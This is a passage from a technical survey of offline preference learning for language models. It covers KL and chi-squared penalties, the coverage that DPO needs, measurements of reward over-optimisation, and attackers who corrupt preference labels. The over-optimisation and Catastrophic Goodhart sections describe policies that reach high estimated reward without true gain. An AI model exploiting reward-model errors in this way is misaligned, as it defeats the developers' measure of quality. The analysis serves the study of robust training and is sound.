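| 0.01 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.26% | 0.0013 |

Huang and colleagues show that the KL learner's loss stays above a constant whenever β is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054 here. Their further claim that no β gives DPO a good compromise in this example is too strong, because the loss is only about 0.01 at β = 0.1 and about 1/√n at β = 1/log n for large n. They refer to a more complex construction that covers every β.

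No rule for choosing the KL policy's β from n alone can work. If the rule sets β at or below 1/(2 log n), it fails on the four-response problem. If β is higher, it fails on two equally common responses whose rewards differ by β. Even with perfect estimates, the KL policy then chooses the worse response 27% of the time and loses 0.27β, which is more than 0.13/log n. This lower bound falls only from 0.015 at n = 10,000 to 0.007 at n = 100 million. The chi-squared policy loses at most β/4 on two equally common responses, and its β can be as small as 1/√n.

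### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model

Whether the KL penalty can control large errors depends on the average of exp(e/β). For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the overestimation not covered by the penalty is σ²/(2β), the same as for the chi-squared penalty. Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are also Gaussian, with standard deviation τ, and independent of the errors. The KL solution then raises the estimated reward by (τ² + σ²)/β and the true reward by τ²/β. The true gain is therefore a fixed share of the estimated gain, and it keeps growing as the penalty is weakened.

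This changes when the tail of the error is heavier than any exponential, because the average of exp(e/β) is then infinite for every β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that, in this case, some policies have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence but are no more useful than the reference policy.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy, for every t above 1. Consider a policy that copies the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a response whose error exceeds a million. The reference policy produces such responses with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹⁸), or about 0.04. With β = 0.1, the penalty is at most about 0.004. The estimated reward rises by about 1,000 or more, but the true reward changes by at most a thousandth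 of its range.

Noise with tails heavier than any exponential is a narrower class than the heavy-tailed noise in the section on ratings. That section's noise ε|ε| is on the boundary of the narrower class, since the average of exp(e/β) is finite only if β exceeds twice the variance of ε. The chi-squared penalty needs only a finite variance, which noise with the t⁻³ tail has.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Developers also commonly clip or normalise rewards, which rules out unlimited errors. But clipping does not solve the earlier problem, because the response that received 69% of the probability had an error of only 1.

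### Adding an explicit uncertainty penalty

A learner can keep the KL term and subtract an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) maximise the KL objective with such a penalised estimate in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Because the solution depends exponentially on the reward, a small penalty can greatly reduce an overestimated response's share. In the example with an overestimate of 1, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the share from 69% to 1.5%, and a penalty of 1 returns it to 0.01%.

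Xiong and colleagues argue that without this correction, existing methods need data covering the whole space of prompts and responses. Like Zhu and colleagues, they analyse linear rewards. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises the resulting guarantee as a loss of order 1/√n under single-policy coverage.

Uncertainty is hard to compute for large networks, and Huang and colleagues consider this perhaps the greatest barrier to using pessimism in language models. Their penalty avoids the problem because it uses only the ratio π/π_ref, which developers can compute for any response.

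### The coverage that DPO needs

DPO has a further weakness when its policies are unrestricted. Suppose there are three responses and people compare only the first two. Their preferences then determine only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so a policy could give the third response 99% of the probability and still fit the data perfectly.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail even if the implied rewards of the first two responses are each accurate, and not just the difference between them. Suppose β = 0.1 and both implied rewards are too low by 0.01. The probability of each response is then exp(−0.1) times what it should be, so 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response. If the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

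The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term. The loss in true reward is at most 9.5% of the reward range and goes to zero as the implied rewards become accurate. The more serious failure occurs when the data determine only a difference, as is usual with comparisons.

Song and colleagues show that DPO succeeds under global coverage, which requires π/π_ref to be at most some number C for every policy and every response. The loss is then at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied rewards. This condition is impractical for long responses, because C must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

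Song and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a local coefficient, for the standard method, which fits a reward model and then samples from the policy during training. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The local coefficient is the largest ratio π/π_ref among policies that satisfy this limit.

This requirement is hardly weaker when every response has positive probability, although they present it as much weaker. Consider a policy that produces one particular response with probability m and otherwise copies the reference policy, under which that response has probability p. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most m log(1/p), and its probability ratio at that response is at least m/p. If p = 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ and the limit on the divergence is 20, m can be 1.8%. The local coefficient is then at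 least 10⁴⁶⁸, compared with 10⁴⁷⁰ for the global one.

The formula for the KL solution gives a better bound. If estimated rewards lie between −R and R, no ratio π/π_ref can exceed exp(2R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 500 million, which is large but does not grow with the number of responses. The same limit holds for DPO if its implied rewards must stay in the same range. In this theory, the methods therefore differ essentially in whether the reward is bounded, and sampling during training is one way to enforce a limit.

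Song and colleagues conjecture that the standard method cannot have a useful guarantee under single-policy coverage alone, because a small KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios. The four-response problem supports this conjecture, since DPO and the standard method produce the same policy there.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model's true quality falls while its score under the reward model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues' experiments, first published in 2022, are the usual reference for it. Song and colleagues tested a remedy, HyPO, that follows from their own analysis. HyPO keeps DPO's objective on the comparison data and adds a KL penalty computed from fresh samples from the model being trained. These samples need no human labels.

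They trained two models to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs of each method, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO's nominal KL penalty did not keep the models close to their reference. A divergence of 69 means that a typical summary is about 10³⁰ times more likely under the trained model than under the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the log-ratio averages at least 1.3 per token. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO again kept it closer to its reference than DPO did.

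The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on drift. For the smaller model, the win rates differed by 4.3 points, and the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for each method. The gap was clearer for the larger model, at 6.1 points. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still has a lower win rate than standard reinforcement learning with a reward model.

They also trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a chat assistant. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the original model scored 8.10, DPO lowered this to 7.75 and HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to single instructions, both methods raised the length-adjusted win rate, from the original model's 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. The same DPO run therefore improved one measure of quality and lowered another, which a single learned reward would not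 show.

### Faster rates for the regularised objective

Several recent theorems give rates near 1/n instead of 1/√n. They measure loss by the KL objective itself, as J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂), which equals β KL(π̂ ‖ π_β) by the identity given with the KL solution. The KL divergence between two similar distributions is roughly quadratic in their difference, so if the reward errors are small compared with β, the loss is about the variance of the errors under π_β divided by 2β. Errors of order 1/√n then give a loss of order 1/(βn).

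Suppose two equally common responses have true rewards that differ by 0.1, again with β = 0.1. The optimum π_β chooses the better response 73.1% of the time. If the learner estimates the difference as 0.12, its policy chooses that response 76.9% of the time and has a regularised loss of 0.0004. Halving the estimation error reduces this loss to about a quarter. However, the learned policy has a higher average reward than π_β because it chooses the better response more often. Its average reward is 0.023 below that of always choosing the better response, while that of π_β is 0.027 below.

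Even with unlimited data, the learner would converge to π_β, so the loss of 0.027 would remain. In general, the ordinary suboptimality is at most the regularised loss plus β log C\*, where C\* is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. Reducing β shrinks the second term but raises the 1/(βn) bound on the first. If β is of order 1/√n, both terms are again of order 1/√n, up to logarithms and coverage factors, so the faster rate does not make the best response easier to find.

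Whether the regularised loss is the right measure depends on what the KL term is for. Xiong and colleagues treat closeness to the reference as part of the goal, because a generative model should keep its diversity. They note that a policy that only maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse to answer. Wu and colleagues add that the regularised loss matches the training objective. These are good reasons if people value what the reference policy preserves. If developers add the penalty only because they distrust the reward model, a fast rate for the penalised objective is weak evidence of the quality they want.

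### What pessimism adds to the fast rate

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of the 1/n rate under single-policy coverage. Its learner also puts a penalised reward estimate into the KL formula.

The direction of an error in the estimated reward matters. In the example with reference probability 0.0001, overestimating the response's reward by 1 lowers the regularised objective by 0.57. Underestimating it by 1 lowers the objective by only 0.00001, because the policy stops producing a response it rarely produced before.

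The proof uses this asymmetry to bound the regularised loss. The loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under some policy between π_β and π̂. If the learner never overestimates, this intermediate policy gives less weight than π_β to responses with large errors. Its mean squared error is then at most the error under π_β, so the data need to cover only π_β. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a fast rate for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over responses from the reference policy. That analysis also relies on pessimism.

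Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine how the rate depends on β for finitely many situations and actions. With S situations, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss of the pessimistic learner is, up to logarithms, at most

SAC/(βn) if β is at least √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) if β is smaller.

C is now the largest ratio π_β/π_ref, so it measures coverage of the regularised optimum. Lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors show that no learner can do much better over the whole class. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one situation, 100 actions, C = 3 and β = 0.2, increasing n from 30,000 to 300,000 reduces the bound from 0.05 to 0.005. With β = 0.01, the same increase reduces it only from 0.1 to 0.032.

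The unregularised rate for one situation was √(C\*/n), without the factor A. However, C and C\* differ when several actions are equally good. If 33 of 100 equally common actions are best, the regularised optimum must spread its probability over all 33, and C is about 3 when β is small. A policy that always picks one of them has C\* = 100. The product AC is then about 300, so the two rates are of similar size.

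### When a greedy learner is enough

A greedy learner puts its unpenalised reward estimate into the KL formula. Ji, Di and colleagues report that *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a 1/n rate for this learner from comparisons, with an extra factor of exp(1/β). This factor reflects the most that the formula can multiply any response's probability when estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because of this limit, the reference data cover every policy the greedy learner could return.

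This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5, so a greedy learner is a reasonable choice at those values. It is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.05. With such a weak penalty, a guarantee for greedy learning requires either an enormous data set or coverage of all policies. Pessimism replaces the exponential factor with the coverage of π_β, which can be far smaller.

With a chi-squared penalty, the greedy learner needs neither pessimism nor a coverage assumption. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that it reaches a loss of ε in the chi-squared objective with a number of records proportional to 1/(βε), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the reward class. In their simulations and in a test on images of handwritten digits, changing the reference policy clearly affected the KL learner's loss but, given enough data, hardly affected the chi-squared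 learner's.

Coverage does not appear in this theorem because the target depends on the reference policy. Suppose a response has reference probability 0.0001 and its true reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared optimum chooses it only 0.11% of the time. A learner that matches this optimum has no loss in the chi-squared objective, but it misses almost all of the possible gain of 1 in reward.

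## Comparisons with a wrong or corrupted noise model

The guarantees for comparisons assume the correct link function, which converts a reward difference into a probability of preference. If the assumed function is wrong, the estimated rewards converge to wrong values. A penalty for sparse data does not correct this, because the error remains even where data are plentiful. The learned policy may still be good, since it depends mainly on how the estimated rewards rank the actions. Whether this ranking is correct depends on which actions people compared.

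### Heavy tails become a different link

A comparison has only two possible answers, so its noise is bounded and cannot have heavy tails. Heavy tails can still occur in the errors a person makes when valuing the responses. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses a standard model of choice, in which a person adds a random error to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the true rewards differ by Δ, the person prefers the better response with probability Φ(Δ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two errors. Bradley–Terry is the case in which Φ is the logistic curve.

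Suppose the difference between the errors instead follows a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Averages of ratings with Cauchy noise do not converge as more ratings are added, but comparisons remain informative because the link Φ(Δ) = ½ + arctan(Δ)/π still rises with Δ. The last column of the table gives the difference that a learner would infer from unlimited answers if it wrongly assumed Bradley–Terry.

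| True difference | Prefer the better response, Bradley–Terry | Prefer the better response, Cauchy | Difference inferred from the Cauchy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 85.2% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 2.70 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96.8% | 3.42 |

Fitting the wrong link compresses large reward differences. When differences are large, a learner that knows the answers follow a Cauchy link needs fewer comparisons than one that receives Bradley–Terry answers. Estimating a difference of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 takes about 3,100 comparisons under the Cauchy link and 22,000 under Bradley–Terry, because under the Cauchy link people still choose the worse response often enough for the learner to estimate how much worse it is.

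### When a wrong link keeps the order

For a single pair, any increasing link gives the right order. A Bradley–Terry fit also orders more than two actions correctly if each action has its own reward parameter and people compare all pairs equally often. At the maximum of the likelihood, each action's overall win rate under the fitted model equals its win rate in the data. Under both the true link and the fitted model, an action with a higher reward has a higher win rate against the same opponents. With unlimited data, the estimated rewards therefore have the same order as the true rewards, as long as no bound on the rewards distorts the fit.

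The argument also works if both actions in a pair are independent draws from one policy, because every action is then compared against the same distribution of actions. Sampling two responses independently from one language model satisfies this condition.

The estimated ranking of actions can be wrong when the actions are compared with different alternatives. Suppose four actions have the rewards below, the link is Cauchy, and people compare only A with B, C with B, and D with C.

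| Action | True reward | Comparison | Estimate under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 93.7% prefer A to B | 2.70 |
| B | 0 | (baseline) | 0 |
| C | 2 | 85.2% prefer C to B | 1.75 |
| D | 4 | 85.2% prefer D to C | 3.51 |

The learner estimates D's advantage over B from two moderate steps and A's advantage over B from one large step. The wrong link compresses the large step more than the moderate ones, so D appears best and the learner loses 1. The pessimistic MLE also chooses D once n is large, because its confidence set shrinks around the wrong estimate.

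Shared features cause the same mistake. Suppose correctness adds 5 to an answer's reward and each worked example adds 2. If people compare either a correct answer with an incorrect one or two answers that differ by one example, a Bradley–Terry fit assigns 2.70 to correctness and 1.75 to each example, so it ranks a wrong answer with two examples above a correct one with none. The argument from win rates no longer applies, because the likelihood now matches a total for each feature instead of a win rate for each action.

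Even when the inferred rewards rank responses correctly, a policy trained on them with a KL penalty can perform worse, because its probabilities depend on the size of the reward differences. With β = 1, a true difference of 5 should multiply the odds of the better response by 148, but the inferred difference of 2.70 multiplies them by only 15.

Most statistical work on the Bradley–Terry MLE proves consistency for data that follow the model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) characterises the reward that the MLE recovers from an arbitrary distribution of comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives consistency guarantees for the misspecified case, with extra terms for the approximation error. These terms measure how poorly the best available model fits, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove them.

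### Answers flipped at random

Some errors, such as a slip of the mouse, do not depend on the size of the reward difference. If each answer flips with probability 20%, a preference probability p becomes 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. When the true difference is 1, the flips lower the preference probability from 73.1% to 63.9%, and a learner that ignores them estimates a difference of 0.57. Its estimate stays below log 4, or 1.39, however large the true difference is.

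If the flip rate is known, the learner can replace p with 0.2 + 0.6p in the likelihood, and its estimate then converges to the truth. It still needs more data than it would without flips. Flipping multiplies each probability's distance from 50% by 0.6, while the variance of a nearly even yes-or-no answer hardly changes, so the effective sample size is about 0.6² × n, or 0.36n.

The loss is much worse for clear preferences. At a reward difference of 5, honest answers favour the worse response only 0.7% of the time, and these rare cases are hard to distinguish from flipped answers. Estimating that difference with a standard deviation of 1 takes about 10,000 comparisons when some answers are flipped, instead of 150, so the corrupted data retain only 1.5% of the information.

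An unknown flip rate is harder to handle. If 63.9% of labels favour one response, the reward difference could be 1 with 20% of labels flipped, or 0.57 with none flipped. Only a pattern across many pairs can distinguish the two explanations, such as a share that never exceeds 80% even for the clearest pairs.

Privacy protection produces flips with an exactly known rate. Wu and colleagues study randomised response, which flips each person's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before the learner sees it. A smaller privacy parameter ε means stronger privacy, and 20% flips correspond to ε = 1.39. Their learner maximises the corrected likelihood, subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward and puts the result into the KL formula. With flip probability f and rewards between 0 and B, its loss in the KL objective is at most of order

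D² e^B log(N/δ) / ( β (1 − 2f)² n ),

where N measures the size of the reward class and D² measures how well the reference data cover the best regularised policy. They compare this with an earlier bound of order 1/((1 − 2f)√n) on the unregularised loss. At 20% flips, the first bound rises by a factor of 2.8 and the second by 1.7, but both imply the same need for 2.8 times as many comparisons.

The factor e^B seems too small when some answers are flipped. It is correct without flipping, because the variance of the answers then shrinks along with the slope of the link function at large reward differences. Flipping keeps the variance high even where the slope is small, so the required number of comparisons grows as e^(2B), the same factor as in the paper's theorem for online learning.

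Wu and colleagues claim that their lower bound matches the upper bound for ε up to 1. The lower bound contains (e^ε − 1)² where the upper bound has (1 − 2f)², and these are within a constant factor of each other in that range. At ε = 5, however, (e^ε − 1)² is about 22,000 and (1 − 2f)² is 0.97, so the lower bound is far too weak to show that the method is optimal.

The method was tested on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 38,821 training comparisons. The third column below shows the effective-sample-size formula applied to that number of comparisons.

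| Training | Share of answers flipped | Effective comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 53.8% |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 47.5% | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 37.8% | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private, ε = 2 | 11.9% | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy | 0% | 38,821 | 70.4% |

The test set had 2,313 comparisons, which gives each win rate a standard error of about one point. Of the private models, only the one with ε = 2 is clearly better than the starting model. The gap between it and DPO cannot be attributed to privacy alone, because their training methods also differ.

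### Answers chosen by an attacker

Random flips are equally likely on every pair, but an attacker can choose which answers to change. Suppose 52.5% of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. An attacker who changes 5% of all answers can lower this share to 47.5%, the same share as if B were better by 0.1 and no answers had been changed. No learner can distinguish the two cases, so every learner loses at least 0.05 in reward in one of them at every sample size.

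Poor coverage makes the attack stronger. If the best action appears in only 1% of the comparisons, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can change the preference label on every comparison that includes it.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues analyse this problem in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), for trajectories of H steps and rewards linear in d features. After seeing the data, the attacker may alter a share η of the records, including both the answers and the trajectories. The learner, which must know η, looks for the reward weights and the subset of (1 − η)n comparisons that jointly maximise the likelihood. It alternates between selecting the comparisons that fit best and refitting the weights. When the data do not cover every direction in feature space, it also keeps a set of plausible rewards and plans pessimistically over them.

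Trimming removes genuine but unlikely answers along with corrupted ones, so it biases the estimate even when nobody has tampered with the data. If 73.1% of people prefer A to B and the learner discards the 5% of answers that fit worst, all from people who prefer B, the share preferring A rises to 77% and the estimated reward difference rises from 1 to 1.21.

The bounds depend on coverage as follows, with all other factors set to 1.

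| Coverage assumed | Loss as a function of η | η = 1% | η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | η exp(√log(1/η)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Directions that matter for the target policy | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus a bounded "generalised coverage ratio" | √η | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The bounds omit n because Mandal and colleagues assume enough data for the corruption term to dominate a remaining term of order 1/√n. For the second row, they require n to be of order H^(3/2)d⁵/η³, which is about nine trillion for 20 steps, ten features and η = 1%.

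The fourth root in the second row comes from the planning method. An existing robust algorithm estimates the value of the best policy to within about √η, but the pessimistic learner uses the slope of this value with respect to the reward weights. Estimating a slope from two inaccurate values leaves an error of about the square root of their inaccuracy, which here is η^(1/4). For the third row, Mandal and colleagues construct an algorithm that returns the slope directly.

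The theorem behind the first row also contains a factor of at least exp(2L), which the summary of results omits. Here L bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector. It can be as large as √H in the paper's model, which makes the factor about 7,700 for H = 20 steps.

### Annotators who disagree

Pooled comparisons from honest annotators can also violate the noise model, even if each annotator follows it individually. Suppose 60% of annotators value A over B by 3 and the other 40% value B over A by 6. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group prefers A 95.3% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. The pooled share for A is 0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 0.2%, or 57%, so the learner estimates that A is better by 0.29. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6.

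The pooled answers are misleading because the link function is nearly flat at differences of 3 and 6, so doubling a preference from 3 to 6 barely changes the answers. If both groups' preferences were ten times weaker, the pooled share for A would be 48.6%, and the learner would correctly choose B.

Using a different increasing link would not fix the example, because the pooled share favours A while the average difference in reward favours B. If the records show who gave each answer, the learner can fit a separate reward for each group and average them, which would favour B. Averaging ratings would also favour B. Both remedies assume that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which cannot be tested with comparisons.

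Pooling can even produce a cycle. If a third of the annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Mind the Gap* notes that no scalar reward can represent such preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a 50% preference in every pair.

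### Learning the link from the data

When a common reward exists, the learner can estimate the link together with the policy. Kallus seeks the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. As in DPO, each candidate policy implies a reward difference for every pair of responses. For each candidate, the learner fits an increasing curve that maps these differences to preference probabilities, choosing the curve that makes the observed preferences most likely. It then picks the policy whose fitted curve gives the highest likelihood.

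Estimating the curve requires enough overlapping comparisons. In the example with three pairs, Cauchy noise with rewards 5, 0, 2 and 4 produces the same preference probabilities as Bradley–Terry with rewards 2.70, 0, 1.75 and 3.51. The best action is A in the first case and D in the second, so no method can determine the best action from those pairs alone. Comparing A and D directly would help, because 75% of people would prefer A in the first case and 31% in the second.

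Triangles of comparisons can distinguish between links because reward differences add up. Suppose 73.1% of people prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C. Then 88.1% should prefer A to C under Bradley–Terry, but only 83.7% under the Cauchy link. Kallus proves that if the data contain such triangles for a rich enough range of reward differences, the answers determine the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. The constant does not affect the policy, and the fixed divergence determines the scale.

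Under further conditions, the learned policy converges to the best one in the policy class, which must contain the true optimum. Two of these conditions conflict. The coverage assumption requires every pair of responses that the reference policy can produce to have positive probability, including pairs of identical responses. The implied difference for an identical pair is exactly 0, but the theorem also requires that no single value of the difference have positive probability. Excluding identical pairs, which carry no information, from the coverage assumption removes the conflict.

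The theorem gives no rate, and Kallus notes that refitting the curve for each candidate can make the objective rough and hard to optimise. He develops two other versions that have rates. The step from an accurate reward to an accurate policy is also weak, because it requires every response the reference policy can produce to have some minimum probability. For responses of hundreds of tokens, that minimum is extremely small.

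*Sign-SZPO* (2025) also does not require a known link function for preference-based reinforcement learning, and warns that assuming the wrong one can cause considerable loss.

### Linear constraints in place of a likelihood

Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, use no link function. They keep every reward function with values between −1 and 1 under which no rejected trajectory beats the chosen one by more than an allowed slack. These conditions are linear in the reward, so standard software can search the set efficiently.

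The motivating example has three actions and an annotator who always prefers action 3 to action 2 and action 2 to action 1. Most comparisons involve actions 1 and 2, a few involve actions 2 and 3, and the reward vector can have length at most 1. Because the answers never contradict each other, the Bradley–Terry likelihood would be maximised by infinite reward differences. Under the length limit, the maximum likelihood estimate uses most of the available length to separate actions 1 and 2, which puts action 2 above action 3. The pessimistic MLE also picks action 2, because action 3 has the larger penalty. With zero slack, the method's linear constraints place action 3 at or above action 2, and any solution without a tie identifies the best action.

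The proof requires the common pair to be about 40 times as frequent as the rare one. Solving the optimality condition directly shows that a ratio of 4.4 is enough. The length limit matters as much as the wrong link, since raising it from 1 to 5 increases the necessary ratio to about 460.

The linear constraints work well here because the annotator never contradicts themselves. Suppose instead that 730 people prefer A to B and 270 prefer B to A. The constraints then require that neither action's reward exceed the other's by more than the slack, and they would be the same if the numbers were swapped. Once every compared pair has answers in both directions, reversing the sign of any permitted reward gives another permitted reward, so the learner cannot tell the best action from the worst, even with unlimited data.

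The simulations of Kim and colleagues do not test this, because their annotator for trajectory comparisons always chose the better trajectory. With this annotator, their linear method's error fell faster than that of the pessimistic MLE. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) more sensibly uses a linear program for noiseless preferences and a Bradley–Terry fit for simulated human preferences.

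Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no optimality guarantee like that of the pessimistic MLE. They instead prove a bound on the probability that a permitted reward violates the slack on a new comparison. With N comparisons, the bound is √(log(1/δ)/(2N)) and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. But the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the reward did not depend on the data.

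In one counterexample, there are a million equally likely pairs of actions, no action appears in more than one pair, and the learner sees 100 comparisons. A reward can agree with all 100 answers but order every other pair wrongly. It then fails on nearly every new comparison, although the theorem gives a bound of 12% at δ = 0.05. If the learner chooses among K candidate rewards, a valid bound is log(K/δ)/N. For a million candidates and 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.17%, which is lower than the original theorem's 1.2%.

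### Preferences without a reward

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, replace the reward with a learned function P that gives the probability of preferring one response to another. These preferences may contain cycles, in which no response is best, so they define the target through a game between two policies. Each policy scores higher when its response is more likely to be preferred, minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. The target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

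Like the learner of Zhan and colleagues, the offline learner takes the worst case over all functions P that fit the comparisons well, but it also takes the worst case over all rivals. If the class has N functions and contains the true one, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4 √( 2 C log(N/δ) / n ).

The coefficient C compares the error in P on pairs that match the target policy against a rival with the error in P on the pairs in the data, taking the worst case over all rivals. With a million functions, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23 when C = 1. Once C reaches about 19, the bound exceeds 1, which is the full range of a win probability.

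Data that cover only the target policy are not enough. Suppose people always prefer A to B and B to X, and nobody compares A with X. A reward model would imply that A beats X, but if preferences need not follow a reward, X could also beat A every time. The best policy always plays A if A beats X, and plays each action a third of the time if X beats A. Ignoring the KL penalty, every learner loses at least 1/6 in win probability in one of these two cases, however often people repeat the first two comparisons.

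Ye and colleagues doubt that long responses can satisfy their coverage condition. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. They conclude that C probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings, and turn to a learner that collects new comparisons during training.

Their evidence that language models need general preferences is mixed. They suggest that reward models are only about 70% accurate in practice because of the limits of Bradley–Terry. But if Bradley–Terry were exactly right and typical reward differences were about 1, even a perfect reward model would predict only about 73% of answers.

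Their own experiment is more persuasive. They trained a reward model and a model of P from the same starting point on the same comparisons. On reasoning questions, the model of P was more accurate at both sizes tested, with 80.7% against 74.2% at 2 billion parameters and 94.8% against 87.8% at 8 billion. Differences elsewhere were small. The advantage on reasoning may have little to do with cycles, since a model that reads both responses together can compare them directly.

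## Accurate rewards with poor policies, and wrong rewards with good ones

A wrong link function can leave an error in the learned reward that more data won't remove, yet the policy that maximises this reward can still be the best one. A reward estimate can also be nearly right on average while the policy that maximises it is bad. Both cases matter for experiments because researchers often judge a learned reward by the score of the policy it produces.

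### A small average error that permits a large loss

Suppose action A has true reward 1, action B has true reward 0, and 99% of the data come from action A. An estimate that gives A its correct reward and B a reward of 1.1 has an average absolute error of only 0.011 on these data. The policy that maximises this estimate always chooses B and earns 1 less than the best policy, the largest loss possible.

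Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They call a data distribution safe for an error ε and a loss L if every policy that is optimal for a reward function with average error at most ε loses less than L. They measure the error relative to the range of the reward, and the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

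A data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy loses at least L and the situation–action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε in the data. This is because a reward estimate can assign the maximum reward to those pairs and be correct on all others. The estimate's average error is then below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it because that policy earns the maximum estimated reward at every step.

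Full coverage makes a distribution safe once the error is small enough. If every action in a bandit has probability at least p in every situation, a loss of L requires an average error of at least pL, because the errors at the best action and the chosen action must add up to at least L. In the example p is 0.01, so any estimate with an average error below 0.01 ranks A first. With 1,000 equally common actions, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. If the average error is ε and there are more than 1/ε bad actions, at least one of them has probability below ε however people collect the data, so no distribution is safe. For an error of 1%, 101 bad actions are enough.

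These results describe what can happen when the error is small, but not how often a fitted reward has such an error. In the four-action counterexample with comparisons, it happens in about 27% of data sets. Like the other failure theorems, these results fix the error first and then choose a distribution that allows a large loss. A penalised learner can avoid the mismatch because it also takes into account that its estimate for B rests on only 1% of the records.

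Fluri and colleagues show that the mismatch persists when the learner is also penalised for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the data in the example come from the reference policy and the learner uses a KL penalty with β = 0.1. Estimating B's reward as 1.1 now does little harm, because the learned policy chooses B only 2.7% of the time. An estimate of 1.5 raises that to 60%, though the average error is still only 0.015.

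If the estimates are bounded between 0 and 1, an average error of ε under the reference policy becomes at most ε exp(1/β) under the trained one. The same factor applies to the greedy learner in the section on language models. It grows exponentially in 1/β, so the guarantee is of little use when β is small.

For trajectories, the same issue appears as a coverage coefficient. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has fixed recordings but can choose which pairs a person compares. Its bound, like that of Zhan and colleagues, multiplies the reward error by such a coefficient and adds a term for errors in the estimated transitions, which more comparisons cannot reduce.

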